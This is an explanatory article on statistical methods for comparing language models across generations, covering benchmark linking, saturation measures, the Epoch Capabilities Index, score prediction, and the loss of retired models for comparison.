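Scores can be close together because a benchmark is too easy or because its slope is too shallow, and testing a single generation of models may not show which. On a third benchmark with a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of −2.5, the current models would score 90, 94 and 96%. These scores are within about two points of their scores on the easy benchmark, a difference that chance alone could explain on a test of 100 questions. The legacy models would score 68, 78 and 85%, compared with 27, 50 and 73% on the easy benchmark, which clearly shows that the third benchmark is much shallower.

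The third benchmark also has a lower difficulty than the easy one, yet the two strongest models score slightly lower on it. This happens because the two benchmarks have different slopes, so their curves cross, at an ability of 2.5. Anyone who compared only the two best models' scores would wrongly conclude that the third benchmark is more difficult.

A shallow slope can be useful for comparisons across generations. With a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 1.5, a benchmark would give the six models 22, 32, 44, 56, 68 and 78%. For each generation, one of the two original benchmarks separates the models better, but on this one neighbouring models are always at least 10 points apart.

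*WeirdML*, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, is among the shallower benchmarks by Epoch AI's estimates. In 2025 its developers ran all the major historical models they could find, back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on the same 19 tasks. Each model usually had five runs per task, with five attempts in each run, and the best attempt counted.

Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well ahead of GPT-4, and OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, was far ahead of both Claude models. Llama 3 405B, which has published weights, matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. Because every model did the same tasks, their scores are directly comparable, unlike the scores each company published at the time on whichever benchmark was then popular.

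### How do shared models link two benchmarks?

A model that took two benchmarks can place both on one scale. The calculation is easiest with log-odds, which turn the S-shaped response curve into a straight line:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. Scores below 50% have negative log-odds, so 27% has log-odds of −1.

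If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, subtracting one equation from the other removes the model's ability:

log-odds on easy − log-odds on hard = difficulty of hard − difficulty of easy

The model with an ability of 2 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. These scores correspond to log-odds of 2 and −1, so the difficulty gap is 2 − (−1) = 3. The legacy model with an ability of 0 scores 50% and 5%, which gives the same gap, 0 − (−3) = 3. One model tested on both benchmarks is therefore enough to measure the gap, even if its ability is not known beforehand.

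If the slopes may differ, one shared model is not enough. A score of 27% at an ability of 2 fits a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, but it also fits a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 4, or a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. A second shared model settles the matter. Since the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, one can choose it so that the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's log-odds on the easy benchmark, x, then equal its ability. If y stands for its log-odds on the hard benchmark, two models give

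slope of hard = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

difficulty of hard = x₁ − y₁ / slope of hard

The model with an ability of 1 has x = 1 and y = −2, and the model with an ability of 3 has x = 3 and y = 0. The slope is therefore 2/2 = 1 and the difficulty is 1 − (−2)/1 = 3, as it should be. Each further model provides a check, because its two scores should fall on the same line.

With real scores, the precision of the estimated slope depends on which models are shared. The standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(N × P(1 − P)) for N questions. With 100 questions, it is 0.2 for a score of 50% but 0.75 for a score of 98%. The slope has a standard error of about 0.44 if the shared models are the current ones with abilities of 2 and 4, and about 0.24 if they are the legacy model with an ability of 0 and the current model with an ability of 3. The second error is smaller because the two models are further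 apart in ability and neither scores as close to 100%.

A shared model can also be too strong or too weak for one of the tests. The model with an ability of 4 has a 16% chance of answering all 100 questions on the easy benchmark correctly, and a score of 100% has infinite log-odds. On multiple-choice tests, one must first correct for guessing by replacing P with (P − c)/(1 − c), where c is the score expected from random guessing. An older model that scores 27% on four-option questions then has a corrected score of under 3%, which is too uncertain to link the tests.

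### Linking with thousands of shared models

Educational testers call this method common-person linking, because the same people take both tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* used it to fit item response models to large benchmarks in parts. The paper split the 5,600 items it kept from HellaSwag into 50 parts and fitted each part separately, using the same 3,467 models. The computation needed for a fit grows with the cube of the number of items, so fitting 50 equal parts takes about 1/2,500 as much computation as fitting all the items at once.

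Each part then has its own ability scale, and the models connect them. The researchers matched the average and the spread of the models' abilities, which testers call a mean-sigma transformation:

A = spread on the target scale / spread on the old scale

B = average on the target scale − A × average on the old scale

new difficulty = A × old difficulty + B

new discrimination = old discrimination / A

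In the six-model example, suppose the hard benchmark's scale has its zero at that benchmark's difficulty. The six models' abilities then range from −4 to 1 on that scale, with an average of −1.5. On the easy benchmark's scale, they range from −1 to 4, with an average of 1.5. The spread is the same on both scales, so A is 1, and the average is 3 higher on the easy benchmark's scale, so B is 3. The hard benchmark's difficulty, which is 0 on its own scale, is therefore 3 on the easy benchmark's scale.

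The method works especially well for language models because every model can answer every item. People get tired and learn from practice, so researchers testing people usually have to rely on a smaller group who took both tests.

To test whether item estimates from older models still work for newer ones, the researchers fitted ARC's items on 2,998 models released before May 2024. They then used a short adaptive test to estimate the abilities of 322 later models and compared the results with estimates from the full set of items. The average error was 0.126 at the strictest setting, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. It was 0.084 for a random group of held-out models and 0.091 for the Mixtral family, whose design differed from that of the other models. In this experiment, the error was larger for later models than for models with an unfamiliar design, but it was still small.

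### How can informativeness be measured?

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the saturation index in their study of 60 benchmarks from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

noise = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

index = exp(−R²)

On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The noise is 3.4 points and R is 0.30, so the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. This result depends heavily on using the square root of n, the number of questions. With n itself (500), the noise would be only 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which counts as low.

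The index depends on which models are the best at the time. In the six-model example, calculated with 100 questions and the top three models instead of the top five, the index for the current models is 0.43 on the easy benchmark and 0.004 on the hard one. For the legacy models, these values are reversed. When those models were the best available, the hard benchmark would have looked partly saturated because they all scored near zero. Akhtar and colleagues would call such a benchmark stagnated, not saturated. They found a possible case in LiveBench, where the top models all scored close to 79% and the index was 0.99. Humanity's Last Exam had an index of 0.22.

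Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high or very high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. Popularity made no clear difference once the researchers took age into account.

Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation, and the researchers recommend larger tests. But part of this correlation comes from the formula for the saturation index. If MATH-500 had 5,000 questions and the models had the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. Larger tests reduce noise, but the correlation does not show that they keep the top scores further apart.

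The study found little evidence that common design choices protect a benchmark from saturation. Saturation did not differ clearly between benchmarks with public and private questions, between multiple-choice and free-text formats, or between templated and other questions. Only four of the benchmarks had private questions, so the study could have missed a benefit from secrecy. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This seems the most useful finding for benchmark design, although the study cannot show that expert authorship was the cause.

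In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues measure single items instead, using both which answer each model chose and whether it was right. Their statistical model assumes that a model either knows an item or does not. Knowing it makes the right answer more attractive by an amount d, the item's discrimination. If four options are otherwise equally attractive, a model that does not know the item picks the right one 25% of the time. When d is 2, a model that knows the item picks the right one 71% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn that on items with low discrimination, a weaker model may beat a stronger one by using shortcuts in the questions.

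### When a smaller model succeeds and a larger one fails

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, look for such cases by comparing models of different sizes from the same family. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks and gave each benchmark three scores:

- **Consistency** is the average Kendall's tau between the benchmark's ranking and those of the other benchmarks in its field.
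- **Discriminability** is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs more than 2 points apart.
- **Alignment** is exp(−12 × r), where r is the share of comparisons in which the smaller model of a family answers an item correctly and the larger one does not.

| Benchmark | Range of scores | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment |
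|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0–53% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| MATH-500 | 49–87% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| ARC | 56–95% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27–71% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| SIQA | 24–53% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

An alignment of 0.23 on SIQA, a test of social intelligence, means that the smaller model was right and the larger one wrong in about 12% of comparisons, compared with about 1% on ARC.

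Discriminability favours hard benchmarks because it divides by the average score. The easy and hard benchmarks in the six-model example have the same gaps between models, in the opposite order, but the easy one would have a discriminability of about 0.36 and the hard one 0.92. The measure also doesn't account for the number of questions. AIME 2024 has 30, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and any two models with different scores count as clearly separated. Chance may also be why AIME 2024 agreed least with the other mathematics benchmarks.

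Alignment has a similar problem. If answers are independent, the models with abilities of 3 and 4 would produce an inversion on 13% of the hard benchmark's questions (0.50 × 0.27) and 2% of the easy benchmark's (0.95 × 0.02). The hard benchmark ranks these two models far better but would get the lower alignment score. A low score is therefore a reason to inspect a benchmark's items, as with SIQA, but it doesn't prove that they are bad.

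In the same data, a new generation seems to differ from the old one in more than overall strength. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, a model of the same generation but ten times as large, the average score rose by 20 points in mathematics and 11 in knowledge and understanding. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, it rose by 29 points in mathematics but only 5 in knowledge and understanding. In log-odds, the mathematics gain was twice the knowledge and understanding gain for the larger model and six times for the newer one. If the scores reflected a single ability with fixed slopes, the two ratios would be the same. The result of linking mathematics benchmarks to knowledge benchmarks through two Qwen models would therefore depend on which two were used.

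### Can one generation be used to judge the next?

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests what a saturated benchmark can still reveal about new models. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release, with all 2023 models in one group, and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all solved it.

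To have something to check the predictions against, they first fitted one item response model per subject to all the results and then held the item estimates fixed. This put models from 2023 to 2026 on one scale. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Period | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 2023 | −0.91 | −1.85 |
| GPT-4o | early 2024 | −0.16 | −1.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | late 2024 | 0.09 | −0.73 |
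| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | early 2025 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | late 2025 | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | early 2026 | 1.76 | 1.68 |

Ability in mathematics rose by 1.49 from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. That is more than the rise from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3.

For the predictions, the researchers used only saturated items that a model had solved, so the scores could not show which model was better. They gave a language model acting as judge two models' correct solutions to the same item and asked which came from the more capable model. On a physics question, for example, one model recalled the answer as a standard result and the other proved it. The judge correctly chose the proof as the stronger model's work.

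Comparisons among the older models, whose abilities were known, showed how strongly the judge reacted to a difference in ability:

log-odds of preferring A to B = sensitivity × (ability of A − ability of B)

Solving the formula for ability shows how able a new model is, given how often the judge prefers it to the older ones. If the sensitivity is 0.8 and the judge prefers the new model 77% of the time, the log-odds are 1.2, and the new model is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 units more able.

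For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's average squared error was 0.26. Guessing the previous group's average ability gave an error of 1.37, about 5.3 times as much. The judge's advantage was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science and mathematics. In a further coding test with all reasoning text hidden, the judge also did better than the guess for six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

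The method failed when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. Calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these five and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. A method calibrated on one generation of models can therefore fail when the next generation solves problems in a new way, which is when a reliable estimate would be most useful. Although the researchers recalibrated the method for every half-year, it also did no better than the simple guess in mathematics in early 2024 and early 2026, or in science in late 2024.

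*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to compare existing answers, in a knockout tournament between eight nearly tied models. On four saturated benchmarks, its rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from judging every possible pair, so the tournament is a good shortcut for full judging. But these correlations are weak evidence that the rankings reflect ability, because the reference rankings also came from a language model's judgments and not from harder questions.

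### What can distort a comparison across generations?

A newer model may have seen the older test during training, and a legacy model may fail the newer test because of the test's format or length. Either problem changes the link between the two benchmarks. The table shows the hard benchmark's estimated slope and difficulty when the shared models are the legacy model, with an ability of 0, and the current model, with an ability of 3.

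| Problem | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| The current model has memorized half of the easy benchmark | 0.81 | 3.7 |
| The grader cannot read half of the legacy model's right answers on the hard benchmark | 1.24 | 3.0 |
| Both | 1.00 | 3.7 |

Memorization by current models and lost answers by legacy models each give a wrong slope on their own, which testing more shared models might reveal. Together they give the right slope but the wrong difficulty. If all the current models had memorized half of the easy benchmark and all the legacy models had lost half of their right answers on the hard one, the six models would still lie almost exactly on one line, so a good fit does not prove that the link between the benchmarks is right.

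Older models can also be contaminated. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. The safest model to test on both benchmarks is one whose training ended before either was public, but it may be too weak for the newer benchmark.

Some older models can't take a newer test at all. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the first with a context length (the amount of text a model can handle at once) long enough for WeirdML. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* has no coding or cybersecurity results for models from before 2025, because too few of them had taken the agent benchmarks in those fields. If an older model scores near zero on a newer test, evaluators need to check its answers for cut-off text and unreadable formats before treating the score as a sign of low ability.

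Old and new scores may also come from different setups. *Agentic WeirdML* gives models a scaffold for working on the WeirdML tasks as agents. With it, Claude Opus 4.7's average score was 11.5 points higher than its best result on the regular version, and GPT-5.5's was 3.3 points higher. Comparing a new model's agentic score with GPT-4's regular score would therefore exaggerate the progress between them, and by a different amount for each new model. Akhtar and colleagues found this problem in published leaderboards, which often use different prompts or scoring rules for the same benchmark.

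Finally, a low score may come from faulty items. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. Suppose that 30% of the hard benchmark's questions are impossible to get right because of such faults. The legacy models would then score 1, 3 and 8%, and each model's scores would give a difficulty gap to the easy benchmark of about 3.4 instead of 3. Based on these models alone, the faulty benchmark would look like a sound one that is slightly harder. The current models would score 19, 35 and 51%, and the estimated gap would rise with their scores, from 3.5 to 3.6 and then to 4.0.

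Strong models can expose faults in this benchmark that weak ones cannot, because no model can score above 70% on it. But memorized answers on the easy benchmark would also widen the gap between current models' scores on the two benchmarks. To distinguish faults from memorization, someone has to read the questions that the best models fail.

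## How can models that never took the same test be compared?

Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests they took. The method for linking two benchmarks through models that took both also works for dozens of benchmarks at once. Another method is to predict the scores the models would have got on the tests they missed.

### A chain of four models

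Suppose models A, B, C and D have abilities of 0, 1, 3 and 4, and three benchmarks have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. Every slope is 1. No model has taken all three tests:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | | |
| B | 73% | 27% | |
| C | | 73% | 27% |
| D | | | 50% |

A and D share no test, but we can estimate the gap between them by adding the log-odds gaps between models that do. B is 1 unit above A on the easy benchmark, C is 2 units above B on the medium one, and D is 1 unit above C on the hard one, so D is 4 units above A. Each step adds some error: with 100 questions per benchmark, the standard error is about 0.30 for the gap between A and B and 0.53 for the gap between A and D.

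If C's score on the medium benchmark is deleted, A and B can still be compared with each other, and so can C and D, but no benchmark connects the two pairs. Adding 10 to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulty of the hard benchmark, or subtracting 10 from all three, would leave every remaining expected score the same, so the table no longer contains any evidence of whether D is better than A.

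Software may still produce a ranking, because many fitting methods add a small penalty for estimates far from zero, and this penalty determines the estimates when the scores alone cannot. Here it would centre each pair and its benchmarks on zero, giving abilities of about −0.75 for A, 0.25 for B, −0.67 for C and 0.33 for D. C would rank below B, although C's true ability is 2 units higher.

Real score tables seldom split into completely separate parts, but few scores may connect those parts. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to a scale of this kind, treating each group as one more model. Average people ranked above experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for language models for a long time, and they had no scores on the hard science tests that the experts had taken. When the lab filled some of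 the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved above average people.

People and language models find different things hard, so a single measure of ability would fit a mixed group badly even if no scores were missing. The lab got the expected order (average people, then educated non-specialists, then experts) after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks, most of them on common sense.

### The Rosetta Stone method, step by step

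The scale the lab used comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests.

They then applied the response curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks. Each model has one unknown number, its ability, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty and its slope, which makes 179 + 2 × 38 = 255 unknowns. The program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It calculates the expected score for each filled cell, subtracts it from the actual score, squares the difference and adds up the squares. Then it keeps adjusting the unknowns to reduce the total until the total stops falling. This method is least squares, with a small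 penalty for extreme estimates. The fit takes a few seconds.

The scores cannot determine all 255 numbers, because shifting or stretching the ability scale does not change any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. Fixing the scale with another benchmark changed the estimates only slightly.

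On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These values mean little on their own, so Ho and colleagues suggest measuring distances in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. The fit uses no release dates, but the estimated abilities still rise steadily over time, which is some evidence that the scale measures progress.

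### How well does one ability predict the scores?

Ho and colleagues found that R², the share of the variance in scores that the predictions explain, averaged 0.71 within benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 within those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the predictions' accuracy, because the program had already used the same scores to estimate the models' abilities.

In a stricter test, they hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. R² was 0.86, and the root-mean-square error was about 10 percentage points. The R² is higher here because the test pools all the benchmarks, and much of the variation comes from differences in their difficulty. With an error of 10 points, the predictions can separate a strong model from a weak one on a benchmark that neither has taken, but they can't rank two models with similar scores. Replacing the S-curve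 with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% gave almost the same accuracy, so the exact shape of the curve matters little.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which included 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The response curve is the same, but Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every unknown instead of one best value. The fit starts from very wide ranges for abilities and difficulties, then draws thousands of combinations of all the unknowns, favouring those that explain the scores well. A model's index is its average over these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

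The Bayesian fit also treats errors differently. Least squares counts a 5-point miss the same wherever it occurs. The index instead assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and narrows towards both ends:

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Here s is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If s is 10 points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and about 3 points at 98%. So a score 5 points away from the expected one is unremarkable in the middle of the scale, but near the top it is strong evidence against the estimates.

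A model gets an index only if at least four of its normalized scores are between 0.1 and 0.9, where scores are most informative. Models that meet this requirement keep all their scores, including those outside that range.

The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, fix the shift and the stretch. Every other model's index follows from

index = 130 + 20 × (ability − Sonnet's ability) / (GPT-5's ability − Sonnet's ability)

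The same formula converts the Rosetta Stone estimates to index points. The last column below shows the values Epoch AI published in September 2026, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Rosetta Stone ability | Converted | Index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
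| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 (fixed) |

The two sets of values differ by at most 1.5 points, so changing the fitting method and using newer data had little effect on these models' values. However, both sets draw on many of the same scores and would share any bias in them.

The anchors have no intervals because their values are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. For strong models, the intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, has one 6.4 points wide. Part of the extra width comes from uncertainty about how far the scale is stretched, and a change in the stretch would move all the top models up or down together. Claude Fable 5's interval (159.3–165.8) overlaps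 heavily with GPT-5.5 Pro's (159.0–164.9), but the overlap alone does not give the probability that Claude Fable 5 is more capable. The share of draws in which Claude Fable 5 is ahead would estimate that probability.

Old and small models have the widest intervals. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B, from April 2023, has an index of 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. One reason is that the bottom of the scale has few strong links. According to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI prioritizes testing leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

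In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record index of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress. A high index does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

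Epoch AI refits the whole table when new scores arrive, so a model's index can change even if nobody has retested it. Claude Opus 4.5 had an index of 149.97 in September and 152 later in the year, on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. The same page lists the highest index of any model as 173, not 174. Differences of a point or two are therefore meaningful only between values from the same fit.

### Why new benchmarks look too hard

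On a new benchmark, nearly all scores may be close to zero, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think this makes their estimates for the newest benchmarks somewhat too high.

Suppose two models with abilities of 2 and 3 take a new test of 100 questions. One extra right or wrong answer for each model changes the estimated difficulty a great deal:

| Right answers, weaker model | Right answers, stronger model | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
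|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.84 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.95 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 13.7 |

If the middle row is right, chance can lower the estimate by 1.6 units or raise it by 7.6. The penalty on extreme estimates reduces such errors but cannot supply the missing information. Ho and colleagues give the newest benchmarks much wider error bars, and the estimates should improve once some models score well above zero on those benchmarks.

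### What counts as one benchmark?

The method uses one average score per benchmark, so MMLU's 14,042 questions count as a single result, and so do GPQA Diamond's 198. Splitting MMLU into two halves and entering them separately would double its weight without adding any evidence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they chose average scores because many benchmarks do not publish results for individual items and they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks. They propose fitting the item results directly once enough are available.

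The same problem arises even when no one splits a test. Adding three coding benchmarks would raise models that are good at coding, even if the three measured nearly the same thing. The Bayesian fit estimates each benchmark's noise separately, which reduces the weight of noisy benchmarks, but it still counts similar ones as separate evidence.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times after dropping benchmarks at random. The estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, close to the original 0.55. This rate is therefore fairly stable, but they did not report how often the order of the leading models changed. When Epoch AI launched the index, it planned to let readers choose their own benchmarks and see the result.

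### One number for models with different strengths

Epoch AI warns that the index may give highly specialized models a low value even when they are very capable in their field, because it is based on a single ability. Ho and colleagues reply that they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work, and that one ability predicts scores on most benchmarks well. They suggest extending the method to several abilities.

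Epoch AI's subject indices, which now include one for cybersecurity, use the same scale as its general index. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. A subject index can rest on just two benchmarks with scores between 5% and 95%, so one unusual result can change it a lot.

Developers may also publish only their best results or train for particular tests. To limit the effect of selective reporting, Epoch AI runs many tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It acknowledges that the index may overrate some models because they were trained for particular tests. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models, which would make the gap between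 the two groups look smaller than it is.

Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported in their own publications with ten they had not. Abilities estimated from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large (average p-value 0.22). The comparison is too weak to rule out a modest effect, and an average over all models could hide a large effect for a few.

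### Predicting the missing scores

Another approach is to fill in the missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks, rather than reduce each model to one ability. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, but 77% of the cells were still empty.

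Their method, BenchPress, first converts percentages to log-odds and puts all benchmarks on a common scale with the same average and spread. It then predicts each missing value as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets serve roughly as ability and difficulty. Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. If v₁ is high for coding benchmarks and low for mathematics benchmarks, a model with a high u₁ gets higher predictions in coding and lower ones in mathematics. The method can therefore represent some specialization that a single ability value cannot. The program estimates the u and v values alternately, holding one set fixed while it improves the other.

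Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two such pairs because adding more made predictions of hidden scores less accurate. They also found that two factors explained 91 to 98% of the variance in parts of the table with no gaps. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because those parts were small. One covered six models on 13 benchmarks, and two factors can fairly easily explain most of the variation among six models.

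When half of each model's scores were hidden, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them. It may have done better with names partly by recalling published scores.

### Can the method handle a newly released model?

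In a more realistic test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only data from models released earlier and a few randomly chosen scores from the model being predicted. The reported median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

However, these figures count the known scores as predictions with zero error. Models in the table have 31 scores on average. If ten are known, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth smallest of the 21 errors on the hidden scores. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the median error on the hidden scores alone, assuming a model with 31 scores and normally distributed errors.

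| Known scores | Reported median error | Hidden scores only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | about 10 |
| 5 | 4.83 | about 6 |
| 10 | 2.57 | about 5 |

The estimate for ten known scores is close to the 4.6 points from the earlier experiment, which counted only hidden scores. The first few results therefore help a great deal, but later ones help less than the reported figures suggest.

The error also depends on which results are known. When these were scores on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the median error over the whole table was 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for five cheaper benchmarks. These figures again count the known scores as zero errors, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked the five benchmarks from the same table they used to measure the error. They recommend repeating the selection for any new table.

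For rankings, the size of a prediction error matters less than whether it changes the order of two models. With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress ordered 83.8% of pairs correctly on a typical benchmark, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of about 0.68. Among pairs at least five points apart, it ordered 92.1% correctly. Predicted scores are therefore good enough for a first selection of models, but when two models have similar scores, both need to take the test.

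### When is a predicted score reliable?

Predictions depend on overlap, as the Rosetta Stone scale does. They were better when the benchmark had many scores and at least one other benchmark closely tracked it, and when the model had many known scores and a close counterpart among the other models. Removing all benchmarks on the same subject made no clear difference, so benchmarks with similar patterns of scores help even if they cover different subjects.

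Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimated the risk of each prediction from such signs and from how much several prediction methods disagreed. The 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 1.83 points. A tester could accept those predictions and run the remaining benchmarks.

The age of the other models matters too. In a separate experiment, the method made worse predictions for the newest third of the models from the oldest third alone than from the middle third alone. The 27 newly released models all came out between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, when reasoning models were already common, so that test did not cover the arrival of the first reasoning models. Predictions based on older models would probably have been much less accurate then.

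Most of the scores in the table came from developers' own publications, which used different prompts, tools and reasoning budgets. BenchPress therefore predicts the score a developer would probably report, including any bias, rather than the score a controlled test would produce. It also cannot detect that a model has memorized a particular test or fails on an unfamiliar kind of task, unless the known scores already contain signs of it.

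## What is lost when older models can no longer be run?

Comparing models of different generations requires some models that have scores on both older and newer benchmarks. Companies often withdraw a commercial model within two years of its release. Outsiders can still use its existing scores after that, but they cannot run it on new benchmarks or repeat old tests to check those scores.

### Which models have gone, and which are next?

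In April 2026 OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, according to its *Deprecations*. The shutdown very probably went ahead, though the evidence is indirect, as OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included these models.

Anthropic has also withdrawn its Claude 3 models. According to its *Model deprecations*, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped answering requests on 19 February 2026, and Claude 3 Haiku stopped on 20 April. The table shows the status of some of the models that matter most for comparing generations.

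| Model | Role in comparisons | Last day on its developer's service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Has a place on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 July 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anchor of the index, at 130 | October 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early model on WeirdML | 5 January 2026, with some access since |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Common starting point for measuring progress | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Oldest model on WeirdML | 23 October 2026 (as scheduled) |
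| o1 | Early score on Humanity's Last Exam | 23 October 2026 (as scheduled) |
| GPT-5 | Anchor of the index, at 150 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o (late 2024 versions) and GPT-4.1 | Link older tests to those of 2025 | 14 January 2027 |

GPT-5.1 will follow on 1 April 2027. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's minimum is now 60 days, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). In 2024 it was six months, and Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* also guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year from launch. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice and set the end date 14 months after release.

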